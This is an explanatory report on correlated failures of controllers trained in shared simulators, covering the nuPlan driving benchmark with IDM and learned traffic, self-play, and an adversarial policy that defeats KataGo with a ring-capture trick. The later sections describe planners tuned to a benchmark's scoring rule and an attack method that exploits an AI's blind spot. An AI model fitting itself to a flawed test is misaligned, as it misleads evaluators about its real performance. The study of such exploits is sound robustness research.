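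E stands for the average and Var for the variance, the average squared distance of θ from its mean. The last step only rearranges the definition of variance. Anyone who assumes independence will calculate E[θ]², which is too low by Var(θ). The variance is positive unless θ is the same in every situation. So unless all situations are equally hard, teams that work in complete isolation will on average produce controllers with correlated failures.

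If the first controller fails, that is evidence that the situation is hard, and in a hard situation the second controller is more likely than usual to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

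Larger differences in difficulty have larger effects. In one example, Eckhardt and Lee assume programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs and never have more than a 10% chance of failing on any input. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the uneven difficulty in the example, it takes 17 programs to reach that standard. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

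### One shared simulator

Sharing a simulator is one way for difficulty to become uneven. In the merging example, where simulated drivers brake without a delay, θ is close to 1 for gaps between 8.3 and 18.3 m and low for wider ones. Consider a milder case with invented numbers. A shared simulator mismodels 1% of the situations that occur in use. Controllers trained in it fail half the time in those situations and once in 1,000 elsewhere. Then

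P(one fails) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0025

If the two controllers failed independently, both would fail in the same situation with probability 0.00599², or 0.000036. The actual probability is about 70 times higher. A manufacturer that installs a second team's controller as a backup and assumes independence would expect both to fail in one of every 28,000 situations, when the actual rate is one in 400. When the main controller fails, the backup has a 42% chance of failing too.

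Almost all of these double failures happen in the mismodelled 1%. If both teams improved their controllers until they never failed anywhere else, the probability of both failing would still be 0.0025. The shared simulator helps developers find and fix failures outside the 1%, but those failures hardly affect the backup's value.

If the car acted on a majority vote, adding a third controller trained in the same simulator would not help much. The vote would fail with probability 0.0050, compared with 0.0060 for a single controller. Adding more such controllers cannot bring the failure probability below 0.0050, because in the mismodelled situations the majority is as likely to be wrong as right.

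### Two methods and two simulators

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Write θ_A(x) for the chance that a controller built with method A fails in situation x, and θ_B(x) for the same chance with method B. Then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods. If situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the controllers fail together less often than independent ones would.

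Suppose the second team in the example trains in a different simulator. It also mismodels 1% of situations, but none that the first simulator gets wrong. Each controller on its own still fails with probability 0.00599. In each simulator's bad 1%, one controller fails half the time and the other once in 1,000, so

P(both fail) = 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.001² = 0.000011

This is less than a third of the independent figure and about 1/230 of the figure with the shared simulator. The two teams are no better at their work than before, and neither simulator is more accurate than the shared one was.

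Most of the gain disappears if the simulators' errors overlap even slightly:

| Share of each simulator's mismodelled situations that the other also mismodels | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000011 | 0.3 times |
| 1% | 0.000036 | equal |
| 10% | 0.00026 | 7 times |
| 50% | 0.0013 | 35 times |
| 100% | 0.0025 | 70 times |

Each simulator mismodels 1% of all situations, so chance alone would produce an overlap of 1%. Real simulators probably overlap more, because many share simplifications such as rigid bodies.

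Developers probably cannot count on a negative covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment rather contrived, and they see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify even an assumption of independence.

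A second method must also produce reliable controllers. If controllers built with method B fail much more often than those built with A, a pair with one of each may fail together more often than a pair built with A, even though the two kinds tend to fail in different situations. All these formulas also give averages over the pairs that teams might build, so a particular pair may have no failures in common or may always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues point out that among the 27 student programs, some groups of three that decided by vote were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

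### When nobody knows where the simulator is wrong

So far the calculation has assumed that the simulator's errors are fixed and known. In practice, developers know that their simulator has errors but not where. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, cover this with a model of uncertain influences that affect both teams, such as corrections to a specification or a common set of test cases. A shared simulator fits the same description. If S stands for the simulator that the teams happen to get, with whatever errors it has, then for a given situation x

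P(both fail in x) = θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) + Cov[θ_A(x; S), θ_B(x; S)]

Here θ_A(x; S) is the chance of failure in x given simulator S, and θ_A(x) is its average over all the simulators the teams might have used. The covariance is also over those simulators.

Suppose that every situation is equally likely to be among the 1% that the simulator gets wrong. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, θ is 0.00599 in every situation, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula is zero. Two controllers trained in the same simulator still fail together with probability 0.0025, which is higher than the independence that zero variance would suggest, and the excess now comes from the covariance. If the two teams use simulators with unrelated errors, the covariance is zero and the joint probability falls to 0.000036.

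A safety engineer who checks a list of situations and finds none unusually hard has therefore not shown that the failures are independent. The engineer also needs to know what the teams had in common. Sharing can still be worthwhile. Salako and Strigini point out that a common influence may improve each version so much that joint failures become rarer even though the correlation rises.

### Errors that add up

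Many controllers are off by some amount without failing outright. For example, 100 farms might draw water from one reservoir, each with a controller that decides how much to draw. Each controller is right on average, but its daily draw is typically too high or too low by 10 m³ (one standard deviation). The reservoir's manager cares about the total, in which errors in opposite directions cancel.

Let each of N controllers have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the sum contains N terms of σ², one for each controller, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

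Var(average error) = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. With N = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the bracket is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307. Three independent controllers would give 0.333 and four would give 0.25, so these 100 average out about as well as three. A thousand or a million controllers would do hardly better, because the bracket never falls below 0.3.

For the reservoir, the total is typically off by 100 m³ if the errors are independent. With ρ = 0.3, it is typically off by about 550 m³, so the manager needs more than five times as much water in reserve for the same level of safety.

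Estimates of ρ from daily records can miss the most important part of the error, the constant bias that the controllers share. Suppose a shared simulator underestimates how well the soil holds water, so that every controller draws 5 m³ too much every day, plus or minus some independent variation. The daily errors are uncorrelated when measured around each controller's own average, but the farms together still take 500 m³ too much per day on average, and adding farms increases the excess. The formula covers this case only if ρ includes the uncertainty about which way the simulator is wrong.

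### Weighting errors by market share

The formula treats every pair of controllers alike, but in practice some will share a tool and others will not. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, deals with this in a model of farms that get fertilizer advice from machine-learning software. Each recommendation has an error with two parts, one common to every farm that uses the same prediction model and one specific to the farm. If n farms divide among several prediction models, and a share q_m of them uses model m, the loss from the total error is

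loss = (λ/2) × [ρ × Σ q_m² r_m + (1 − ρ)/n × Σ q_m r_m]

where r_m is the mean squared error of model m, ρ is the part of it common to all that model's users, and λ is the weight that society puts on the squared average error. The sums run over all the models in use. If every farm uses one model, the bracket becomes r × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ], which is the variance formula again.

Errors average out less when a few models hold most of the market. If all models are equally accurate and their common errors are unrelated, the loss depends on the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use to measure market concentration. With 100 farms and ρ = 0.3, four models with equal shares make the errors average out like those of about 12 independent farms. If one model has 70% of the market and three others have 10% each, the errors average out like those of about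 six. The same weighting would apply to simulators, with q_m as the share of controllers trained in simulator m.

Belgaid applied the model to five Moroccan cereal systems, such as rainfed barley and irrigated wheat, using published accuracy figures for nine kinds of prediction model. Spreading farms over the three most accurate kinds, while letting the average squared error rise by at most 10%, lowered the modelled loss by 11% to 42%. In four of the five systems, more than 80% of farms still used the most accurate kind.

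These percentages depend on values that Belgaid assumed rather than measured, 0.25 for ρ and 20 for λ. The accuracy figures describe how closely the software reproduces existing recommendations, which may themselves be poor advice. The sensitivity tests are more informative. The gains fell to between 1% and 16% when the common errors of different models had a correlation of 0.5. There was no material gain at correlations of 0.95 or higher, so farms that use different products with nearly the same errors are no better protected than farms that all use one.

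With λ = 0, when nothing depends on the total, spreading farms over several models had no benefit either. Dividing them equally increased the loss because it moved some farms to less accurate software.

### When coincidence matters

If controllers operate separately and the harm from each failure does not depend on whether others fail, correlation between failures does not change the expected total harm. The expected number of failures is the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures coincide.

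A shared simulator makes failures bunch together. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots all meet the same conditions on a given day, and each fails with the probabilities of the 1% example. With a shared simulator, about one robot a day fails on 99 days out of 100, and about 500 fail on the remaining day. With independent failures, about six fail every day. The long-run average is 5.99 a day in both cases. If a passer-by can set a fallen robot upright, the bunching does no harm. But if the robots depend on one recovery crew that can fetch 20 a day, the crew will almost always cope with independent failures and will be overwhelmed one day in 100 by correlated ones. Any shared reserve has the same weakness, including the water in the reservoir.

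Two robots in different cities will seldom meet the same rare situation on the same day, so a shared blind spot need not make them fail simultaneously. A backup is more exposed because it always meets the same situation as the controller it backs up. The joint probability then applies in full, and the factor of 70 in the example applies to the number of accidents.

Correlation can even reduce harm where a single failure is enough to cause it. Suppose two automated cars approach the same merge and collide if either controller fails. The probability that at least one fails is 2 × 0.00599 minus the probability that both do. This probability is 0.0095 with the shared simulator and 0.0120 with two simulators whose errors do not overlap. Sharing a simulator results in about a fifth fewer collisions because the controllers sometimes fail at the same merge, where two failures cause only one collision.

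It also matters whether the controllers fail in the same way. Some systems run two programs and compare their outputs. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, and a flap control system on the Airbus A310 that disconnected after a disagreement, leaving the crew to fly with backup procedures. When both programs are wrong, such a system is safe as long as their answers differ. If a simulator leaves out sirens, one controller may drive on while the other brakes, and the disagreement can trigger a safe stop. Two controllers that both learned to merge into a 9 m gap will agree, so the comparison will give no warning.

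## Shared models of other drivers in self-driving research

Many research teams test their driving software among simulated cars that all follow one formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and some train it there too. In 2025 two groups replaced these cars with ones that had learned from recordings of real traffic, and reran existing planners, the parts of driving software that choose a car's path and speed. Scores changed in both experiments, so the formula had affected the earlier results. But the two groups disagree about which planners had benefited from it, and neither experiment shows by itself that the planners shared a blind spot.

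### The Intelligent Driver Model

Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published the IDM in 2000, in a paper on traffic congestion. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

On an empty road, a car at rest accelerates at its maximum rate, a. The term with the desired speed, v₀, grows as the car gets faster and cancels the 1 when the car reaches that speed. The exponent δ, usually 4, determines how late the car eases off. The last term makes the car respond to the one ahead by comparing the actual gap, s, with a desired gap, s*. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a time T, and an allowance for approaching a slower car, which depends on a comfortable braking rate,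 b.

With a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, v₀ = 15 m/s and δ = 4, a car that follows another at 10 m/s has a desired gap of 17 m and settles 19 m behind it. If a third car moves in 6 m ahead at the same speed, the formula gives braking of 7.2 m/s², close to an emergency stop, whereas a human driver would usually lift off the accelerator and let the gap grow. If the third car is 4 m/s slower, the formula gives 26 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage, so a simulator has to cap it.

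The formula has no term for the third car until it is in the lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM cars ignore an attempted lane change beside them and then brake too hard if the other car merges anyway. Real drivers may notice the attempt and make room, or close the gap to keep the other car out. IDM cars are therefore less helpful than a considerate driver before a merge and more accommodating than most drivers after it. A planner that waits for an IDM car to make room may wait in vain, while one that squeezes in will succeed, as in the merging example.

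The formula sets only the speed, so a simulator needs another rule for steering. In the nuPlan driving benchmark, IDM cars start from the position and speed of a recorded car, then follow the centre of the lane and do not steer around obstacles. Karnchanachari and colleagues introduced them because replayed cars cannot respond when a planner departs from the recording, which causes collisions that would not happen in real traffic. IDM cars reduce these false collisions and allow scenes to run for longer.

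### How a planner built on the IDM won the nuPlan challenge

nuPlan also comes with a simple planner that itself drives by the IDM. Among IDM cars it scored 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for the learned planner UrbanDriver. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that this comparison might be unfair, because the planner and the cars around it follow similar assumptions.

The concern became more pressing in 2023, when a mostly rule-based planner won the first public nuPlan challenge, scoring 0.895 overall to the runner-up's 0.875. It was a version of PDM-Closed, which Daniel Dauner, Marcel Hallgarten, Andreas Geiger and Kashyap Chitta developed. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. It finds the centre line of its lane and uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate paths along it, with different target speeds and small sideways offsets. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that all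 other cars will keep their present speed and direction, then scores the results for safety, progress and comfort and drives the best one.

The winning entry added a learned correction to the later part of the path. This helped because the overall score was an average of three tests, one of them open-loop. On nuPlan's validation scenes, the planner scores 42 out of 100 in open loop without the correction (PDM-Closed) and 84 with it (PDM-Hybrid). Both versions score 93 in closed loop, so the correction contributed little to the driving itself.

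PDM-Closed's lead does not seem to come from sharing the IDM formula with the simulated traffic. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran it on Val14, a standard set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes of 14 types. It scored 92.8 among cars replayed from the recordings and 92.1 among IDM cars. Its lead more likely comes from its internal scoring, which closely resembles nuPlan's. The scenes are also easy. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue that lane following with a collision check is nearly enough to solve Val14.

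Jaeger and colleagues, three of whom had worked on PDM-Closed, later built a learned planner, CaRL, by reinforcement learning in nuPlan's simulator. Its reward is the share of the route it completes, reduced for faults such as speeding, and a collision ends the run. This version scored 90.6 among IDM cars. The team then trained another version with a reward that copied the weights in nuPlan's score. It scored 93.1, ahead of PDM-Closed. They don't recommend that reward for general use because it made driving worse in the CARLA simulator. The hand-written rules of PDM-Closed and the trained network of the tuned CaRL were thus both fitted to the same scoring rule.

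### Thirteen planners among learned cars

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with SMART, a model that learns traffic behaviour in roughly the way a language model learns text. SMART has a vocabulary of 1,024 movements, each half a second long. It uses the map and the recent positions of the surrounding cars to predict which movement each car will make next. The team trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. Every half second during a test, it uses the previous second of traffic to give each car its most probable movement. SMART cars change lanes, make U-turns, stop at the roadside and respond to cars in neighbouring lanes.

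The team tested 13 published planners without retraining them. Six had learned by imitating recorded human drivers, four combined learning with rules, two used rules alone, and one was CaRL. The team also replayed the path of the human driver in each recording. In addition to Val14 it used Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes. To assemble that set, its creators had run PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 with the lowest scores. The average changes from IDM to SMART cars, in points out of 100, were:

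| Planner type | Number of planners | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-learned | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Hybrid | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Recorded human path | – | −4 | −5 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation-learned planners deteriorate in simple scenes and rule-based ones in hard scenes. The groups are too small for their averages to be strong evidence. On Val14, the rule-based average combines no change for the IDM planner with a four-point loss for PDM-Closed. On the hard set, the IDM planner lost seven points and PDM-Closed only two. The 13 planners are also not all independent, because PDM-Closed, PDM-Hybrid and the imitation-learned PDM-Open come from the same team, and the hybrid planner PLUTO selects its path with PDM-Closed's scoring module.

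The changes vary greatly by type of scene. In "stopping with lead" scenes, where the car ahead stops, all 13 planners lost points, from 3.9 for GameFormer to 26.4 for DTPP, both hybrid planners. Nearly all also did worse behind long vehicles and in stationary traffic. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, IDM cars yield early and leave large gaps, which especially helps learned planners.

In lane-change scenes, ten of the 13 planners scored higher in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. The IDM planner gained the most, 9.2 points, and six of the others gained less than two. Neither the IDM planner nor the IDM cars around it can react to cars in the next lane, so each may not react to the other until they share a lane. SMART cars react to the planner's car in time. Lane changes therefore looked harder in IDM traffic than in SMART traffic, while stopping behind another car looked easier.

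Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes from interPlan, a benchmark that adds cars to nuPlan scenes, with ten scenes each of light, medium and dense traffic. CaRL scored higher among SMART cars than among IDM cars in light traffic (69 against 63) and medium traffic (49 against 38). In dense traffic, it scored 66 among IDM cars but 29 among SMART cars. The team takes this as a sign that CaRL depends on the IDM cars used in its training.

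The fall is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only ten scenes, each worth up to ten points, so failing about four more would be enough to cause it. Two planners that had learned only from recorded human driving, GC-PGP and PlanCNN, fell further, from 61 to 0. Hagedorn and colleagues note that a lane change at this density is often impossible among SMART cars. A planner can enter a dense line of IDM cars because the car behind will brake, but SMART cars may leave no room, however the planner learned to drive.

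### A second replacement with different results

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), published a month after Hagedorn and colleagues' paper, introduced another version of the benchmark with learned cars. A diffusion model generates each car's path by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. As with SMART, PDM-Closed scored lower on Test14-hard than it had among IDM cars, falling from 75.19 to 67.33. But PlanTF, an imitation-learned planner, rose from 60.34 to 73.41, whereas it had lost a point among SMART cars. Four of the five learned planners improved, and the fifth, RasterModel, fell slightly. The recorded human path's score rose from 68.80 to 85.85, whereas it had fallen from 69 to 64 among SMART cars.

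Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic had hidden the strengths of learned planners. Hagedorn and colleagues had concluded that it made nearly all planners look better than they were, and that on ordinary scenes it affected imitation-learned planners most. The two teams tested only some of the same planners, but both used nuPlan's recordings and closed-loop score, and both present their simulated cars as more realistic than IDM cars.

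nuPlan-R and SMART differ mainly in how many cars react. SMART controls every car, while nuPlan-R's model controls only the cars that interact most with the planner, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. To choose the reacting cars, nuPlan-R scores each car by adding up its closeness to the planner's car, its difference in speed and its difference in heading. A car that drives alongside at the same speed scores only for closeness, so nuPlan-R may leave it on its recorded path if other cars score higher, even though this car matters most in a lane change. The diffusion model also takes a goal for each reacting car. If the goals come from the recording, they will steer those cars back towards their recorded paths too.

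This would explain the rise of the recorded human path. A replayed driver cannot brake or swerve to avoid other cars, so the path is safe only while those cars are roughly where they were in the recording. Jaeger and colleagues found that on Val14, the same human path scored 93.5 among replayed cars and 80.3 among IDM cars, with most of the loss coming from collisions. The score therefore reflects how far the simulated traffic has drifted from the recording, and is a poor measure of how well a person would drive in that traffic.

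Planners that imitate recorded drivers should benefit for the same reason, since they tend to stay near the human path. One can check this with scores from another paper. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, list results for replayed cars and for SMART cars on the same hard scenes. Combined with the nuPlan-R scores, they give:

| Planner | IDM cars | SMART cars | nuPlan-R cars | Replayed cars |
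|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.3 | 65.1 |
| PDM-Hybrid (hybrid) | 76.1 | 72.2 | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| PlanTF (imitation-learned) | 60.3 | 57.5 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation-learned) | 68.8 | 63.1 | 75.7 | 76.0 |

The nuPlan-R scores are all within four points of those for replayed cars. On Test14-random, a random selection of scenes, they are within one point for all four planners. So for these planners, nuPlan-R gives much the same results as the old replay test, in which the other cars could not react. It may still be more realistic where the planner and a nearby car respond to each other, but this hardly affects the scores. SMART cars, in contrast, give the same broad ranking as IDM cars.

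The choice of scenes also works against PDM-Closed, because Test14-hard consists of scenes in which it did badly. If those scenes were selected using replayed traffic, PDM-Closed should do worst when the other cars are replayed and in any test that resembles replay, as it does here. On the random scenes, switching to nuPlan-R lowered PDM-Closed's score by only about one point, from 91.64 to 90.62, and it still scored highest of all the planners.

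It remains unclear which cars are closer to real traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART cars were on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. Yet the recorded human path did worse among SMART cars. nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds, so the cars have time to drift further. Peng and colleagues compared how much time cars had before a potential collision, and found their own simulated cars much closer to the recordings than IDM cars. Both studies measure similarity to the recordings, which doesn't show whether a simulated driver responds realistically when a planner does something the recorded human did not do.

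### Harder traffic or a shared error

If the SMART results are right, nearly every planner does worse than its score among IDM cars suggested. The planners may have adapted to IDM cars, in which case they share an error, or SMART traffic may be harder for any driver. The drop in scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

The two explanations differ on which planners should lose the most points. If training among IDM cars had created a blind spot, CaRL should lose more than planners trained without them. On Val14 it lost three points, while the imitation-learned planners, trained mostly on recorded driving, lost 5.17 on average. CaRL also scored highest on both sets when driving among SMART cars, with 82 on the hard scenes compared with 74 for PDM-Closed. There is no sign in these figures that CaRL learned to exploit IDM cars.

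CaRL's training may have kept it from relying on other cars to brake. Jaeger and colleagues used IDM cars in about half of its training runs and replayed cars in the other half. Replayed cars never brake for anyone, so a policy that relied on others to brake would have crashed often in those runs. This suggests that mixing two flawed models of other drivers can prevent a controller from exploiting either one. But the team did not report a version trained only with IDM cars, so it is unclear how much the mixture helped.

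Imitation-learned planners could still share an error through testing, because their developers compared and selected designs by their nuPlan scores. There is no sign in the scores, though, that IDM cars made the test easy for these planners. On Val14, PlanTF's score fell from 84.6 among replayed cars to 76.1 among IDM cars, and Diffusion Planner's fell from 89.6 to 82.7. PlanTF also completed much less of its routes among IDM cars. Jaeger and colleagues observed that IDM cars regularly blocked the road, which makes IDM traffic harder than the recording for a planner that hesitates behind a blockage.

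*Driving is a Game* provides clearer evidence that developers adapt their designs to IDM cars. Its planner uses a learned model to predict what other drivers will do, but the model predicts IDM cars badly because they do not move like people. For the standard nuPlan tests, the team therefore added a filter that assumes other cars keep their present speed and direction, which is closer to how IDM cars behave over short periods. On Test14-hard, the filter raised the score among IDM cars from 79.57 to 83.00. The team says it added the filter to compensate for unrealistic traffic, and it left the filter out for the tests among SMART cars. Another team might make the same change after seeing the score improve, without knowing why it helped.

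The same paper shows how much a result can depend on the traffic model. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes, scored 84.07 on the 30 interPlan lane changes among IDM cars and 63.40 among SMART cars. From the IDM result alone, lane changes in crowded traffic would have looked nearly solved. SPDM assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction whatever it does, so it may well make mistakes when SMART cars respond to it.

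*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* comes closest to separating harder traffic from a learned dependence. Its authors trained a policy by self-play, in which one policy drives all the cars in a scene at once, and then tested it among eight kinds of traffic. For comparison, they ran three planners that had never met the self-play cars: PDM-Closed, the IDM planner, and SMART used as a planner. On 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, the scores were:

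| Planner | Among IDM cars | Among self-play cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 46.7 | 59.5 | +12.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 29.1 | +5.1 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 33.3 | +5.6 |
| IDM planner | 15.1 | 20.5 | +5.5 |

The three other planners also did better among the self-play cars, so this traffic is easier for all four planners. The self-play policy gained about seven points more than the others, perhaps because it was meeting familiar opponents. In percentage terms, however, its gain of 27% was within the others' range of 20% to 36%.

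The collision figures are more convincing. Among cars driven by its own policy, the self-play planner caused almost no collisions at any stage of training. Among IDM cars it caused about ten times as many, and this did not steadily improve even over 100 billion steps of simulated driving. More training made the policy reliable with the drivers it knew and left it unreliable with others. (The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs, which limits what the result says about city driving.)

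Sharing a formula with the surrounding traffic gave the IDM planner no comparable advantage on these interactive scenes. It scored 15.1 among IDM cars and 15.7 among SMART cars. Rankings depended more on the scenes than on the traffic. The self-play policy beat PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic on the interactive scenes but lost to it in all eight on randomly chosen scenes. A team that replaces its IDM cars but keeps testing on easy scenes may therefore miss the weaknesses it is looking for.

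Like the PolySim averages, these scores do not show whether different planners fail in the same scenes. Some of the loss in the stopping scenes may come from harsh braking or short gaps rather than crashes. Aron Distelzweig worked on *When Planners Meet Reality*, *Driving is a Game* and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, so the three papers do not independently confirm each other. The results that disagree come from nuPlan-R, which a separate team produced.

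### Successors to the IDM

Hagedorn and colleagues propose SMART traffic as a new standard for nuPlan, and Peng and colleagues propose their own simulated cars. If researchers adopt either as the standard, they will again share a single model of other drivers, with its own errors.

Hagedorn and colleagues run SMART so that each car always makes its most probable movement, which suggests a shared blind spot. Suppose that in some situation 19 drivers out of 20 brake gently and one brakes hard. If gentle braking is the most probable movement, a SMART car will brake gently every time, and no planner will be tested against hard braking in that situation. Hagedorn and colleagues recommend testing with random choices next, which their software supports. Random choices would bring back rare behaviour that the model has learned, but not behaviour missing from the recordings. SMART also learned from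 the same nuPlan recordings as many of the planners it is used to test, so the same situations may be missing from the training of both.

More realistic simulated cars may still be worth the risk. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* rates the realism of a small version of SMART, using a measure from a traffic-model contest run by the robotaxi company Waymo. On interactive scenes, it scored 0.74, about halfway between cars driven by the IDM formula (0.67) and recorded human traffic (0.80).

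Researchers are already building other traffic models from SMART. *RLFTSim* (2026) improves a small version of SMART with reinforcement learning, then compares the result with another version of SMART fine-tuned with CAT-K, the method behind AlpaGym's traffic model. Traffic models with different names can therefore be built from the same model, just as different simulators can contain the same physics engine.

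The IDM is also still in use. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a planner on data from a simulator where every vehicle follows the IDM. The planner's own car moves according to a model learned from a real Lexus, but the drivers around it still follow the IDM's formula from 2000. A planner can thus learn the IDM's assumptions by imitation, without any reward for exploiting them.

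Training among learned cars might reduce the dependence on the IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training CaRL among SMART cars. Testing that version and the original in both IDM and SMART traffic would show how much each had adapted to the cars it trained with. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. AlpaGym lets developers train a policy in learned traffic, but the policy can improve there by adapting to the traffic model's errors, so a gain in the same traffic would not show how much it had adapted to those cars.

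There is only indirect evidence about which traffic models companies use for cars on the road. nuPlan comes from Motional, a robotaxi developer, and its recordings include routes that Motional's robotaxis typically drive in Las Vegas. Employees of Bosch, a major supplier of car parts, helped write *When Planners Meet Reality*, *Driving is a Game* and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. Researchers in the industry therefore know the IDM's faults well. Outsiders cannot tell from their papers whether Motional or Bosch tests its products among cars driven by the IDM, by a learned model, or by some private model whose errors they cannot examine.

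## Training against copies of oneself and against simulated users

nuPlan's simulated drivers follow a formula or a model learned from recordings. In many games, and in some driving research, an agent instead trains against copies of itself. Developers of customer-service agents use language models to play the customers. An agent can do very well with these counterparts and badly with strangers. The best evidence that separately built agents share such a weakness comes from the board game Go, where several programs lose to the same trick.

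### Self-play

In self-play, an agent plays both sides of a game, so it can train without records of human games. The learning algorithm makes winning moves more frequent, and because both players use the same network, the opponent improves as fast as the agent.

The agent's results against itself reveal little about its weaknesses. It wins half of these games whether it plays like a beginner or a champion. A more useful measure is exploitability, which for an evenly balanced game is

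exploitability = (win rate of the best possible opponent) − 50%

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best possible opponent for an agent. Researchers instead train an opponent against a fixed copy of the agent. That opponent's win rate is a lower limit on how often the best possible opponent would win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that some idealized forms of self-play provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training can stop well short of that, because an agent meets only the positions that its own style of play produces. Once it learns that a plan usually loses, it stops trying the plan, and its copies no longer get practice against it. KataGo's public training site lists about 95 million self-play games since late 2020, so a position that comes up once in ten million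 games would have appeared in about ten of them.

Self-play removes many weaknesses. If an exploit is easy to find, the agent will probably stumble on it, win with it, and then learn to defend against it. The exploits that remain are mostly ones the agent's own play rarely leads to.

Self-play has a further problem in driving, because the other drivers on a real road are people. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play with rewards for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Cars trained on such rewards can accelerate unnaturally or swerve too sharply. The team added a reward for moves that were likely under a model of human driving, and a penalty for departing from that model. The cars' average distance from recorded human paths then fell from 12.7 to 4.1 m. The collision rate hardly changed (3.8% before and 3.6% after),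 so the original cars had learned to avoid each other without learning to drive like people.

Chang and colleagues used CAT-K, the method behind AlpaGym's traffic model, for the human model. Developers who tie their self-play to the same human model may also pick up its errors.

### A pattern that beats Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human professional. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

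The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary against the protected version. This adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before the capture.

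Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

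A computer applies the rules of Go exactly, so a Go program's blind spots can't come from errors in the simulator. The remaining possible causes lie in how the program learned, including its opponents, network and training games.

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should practically never beat a superhuman program. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo.

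People have had more success with the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, playing without computer help. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

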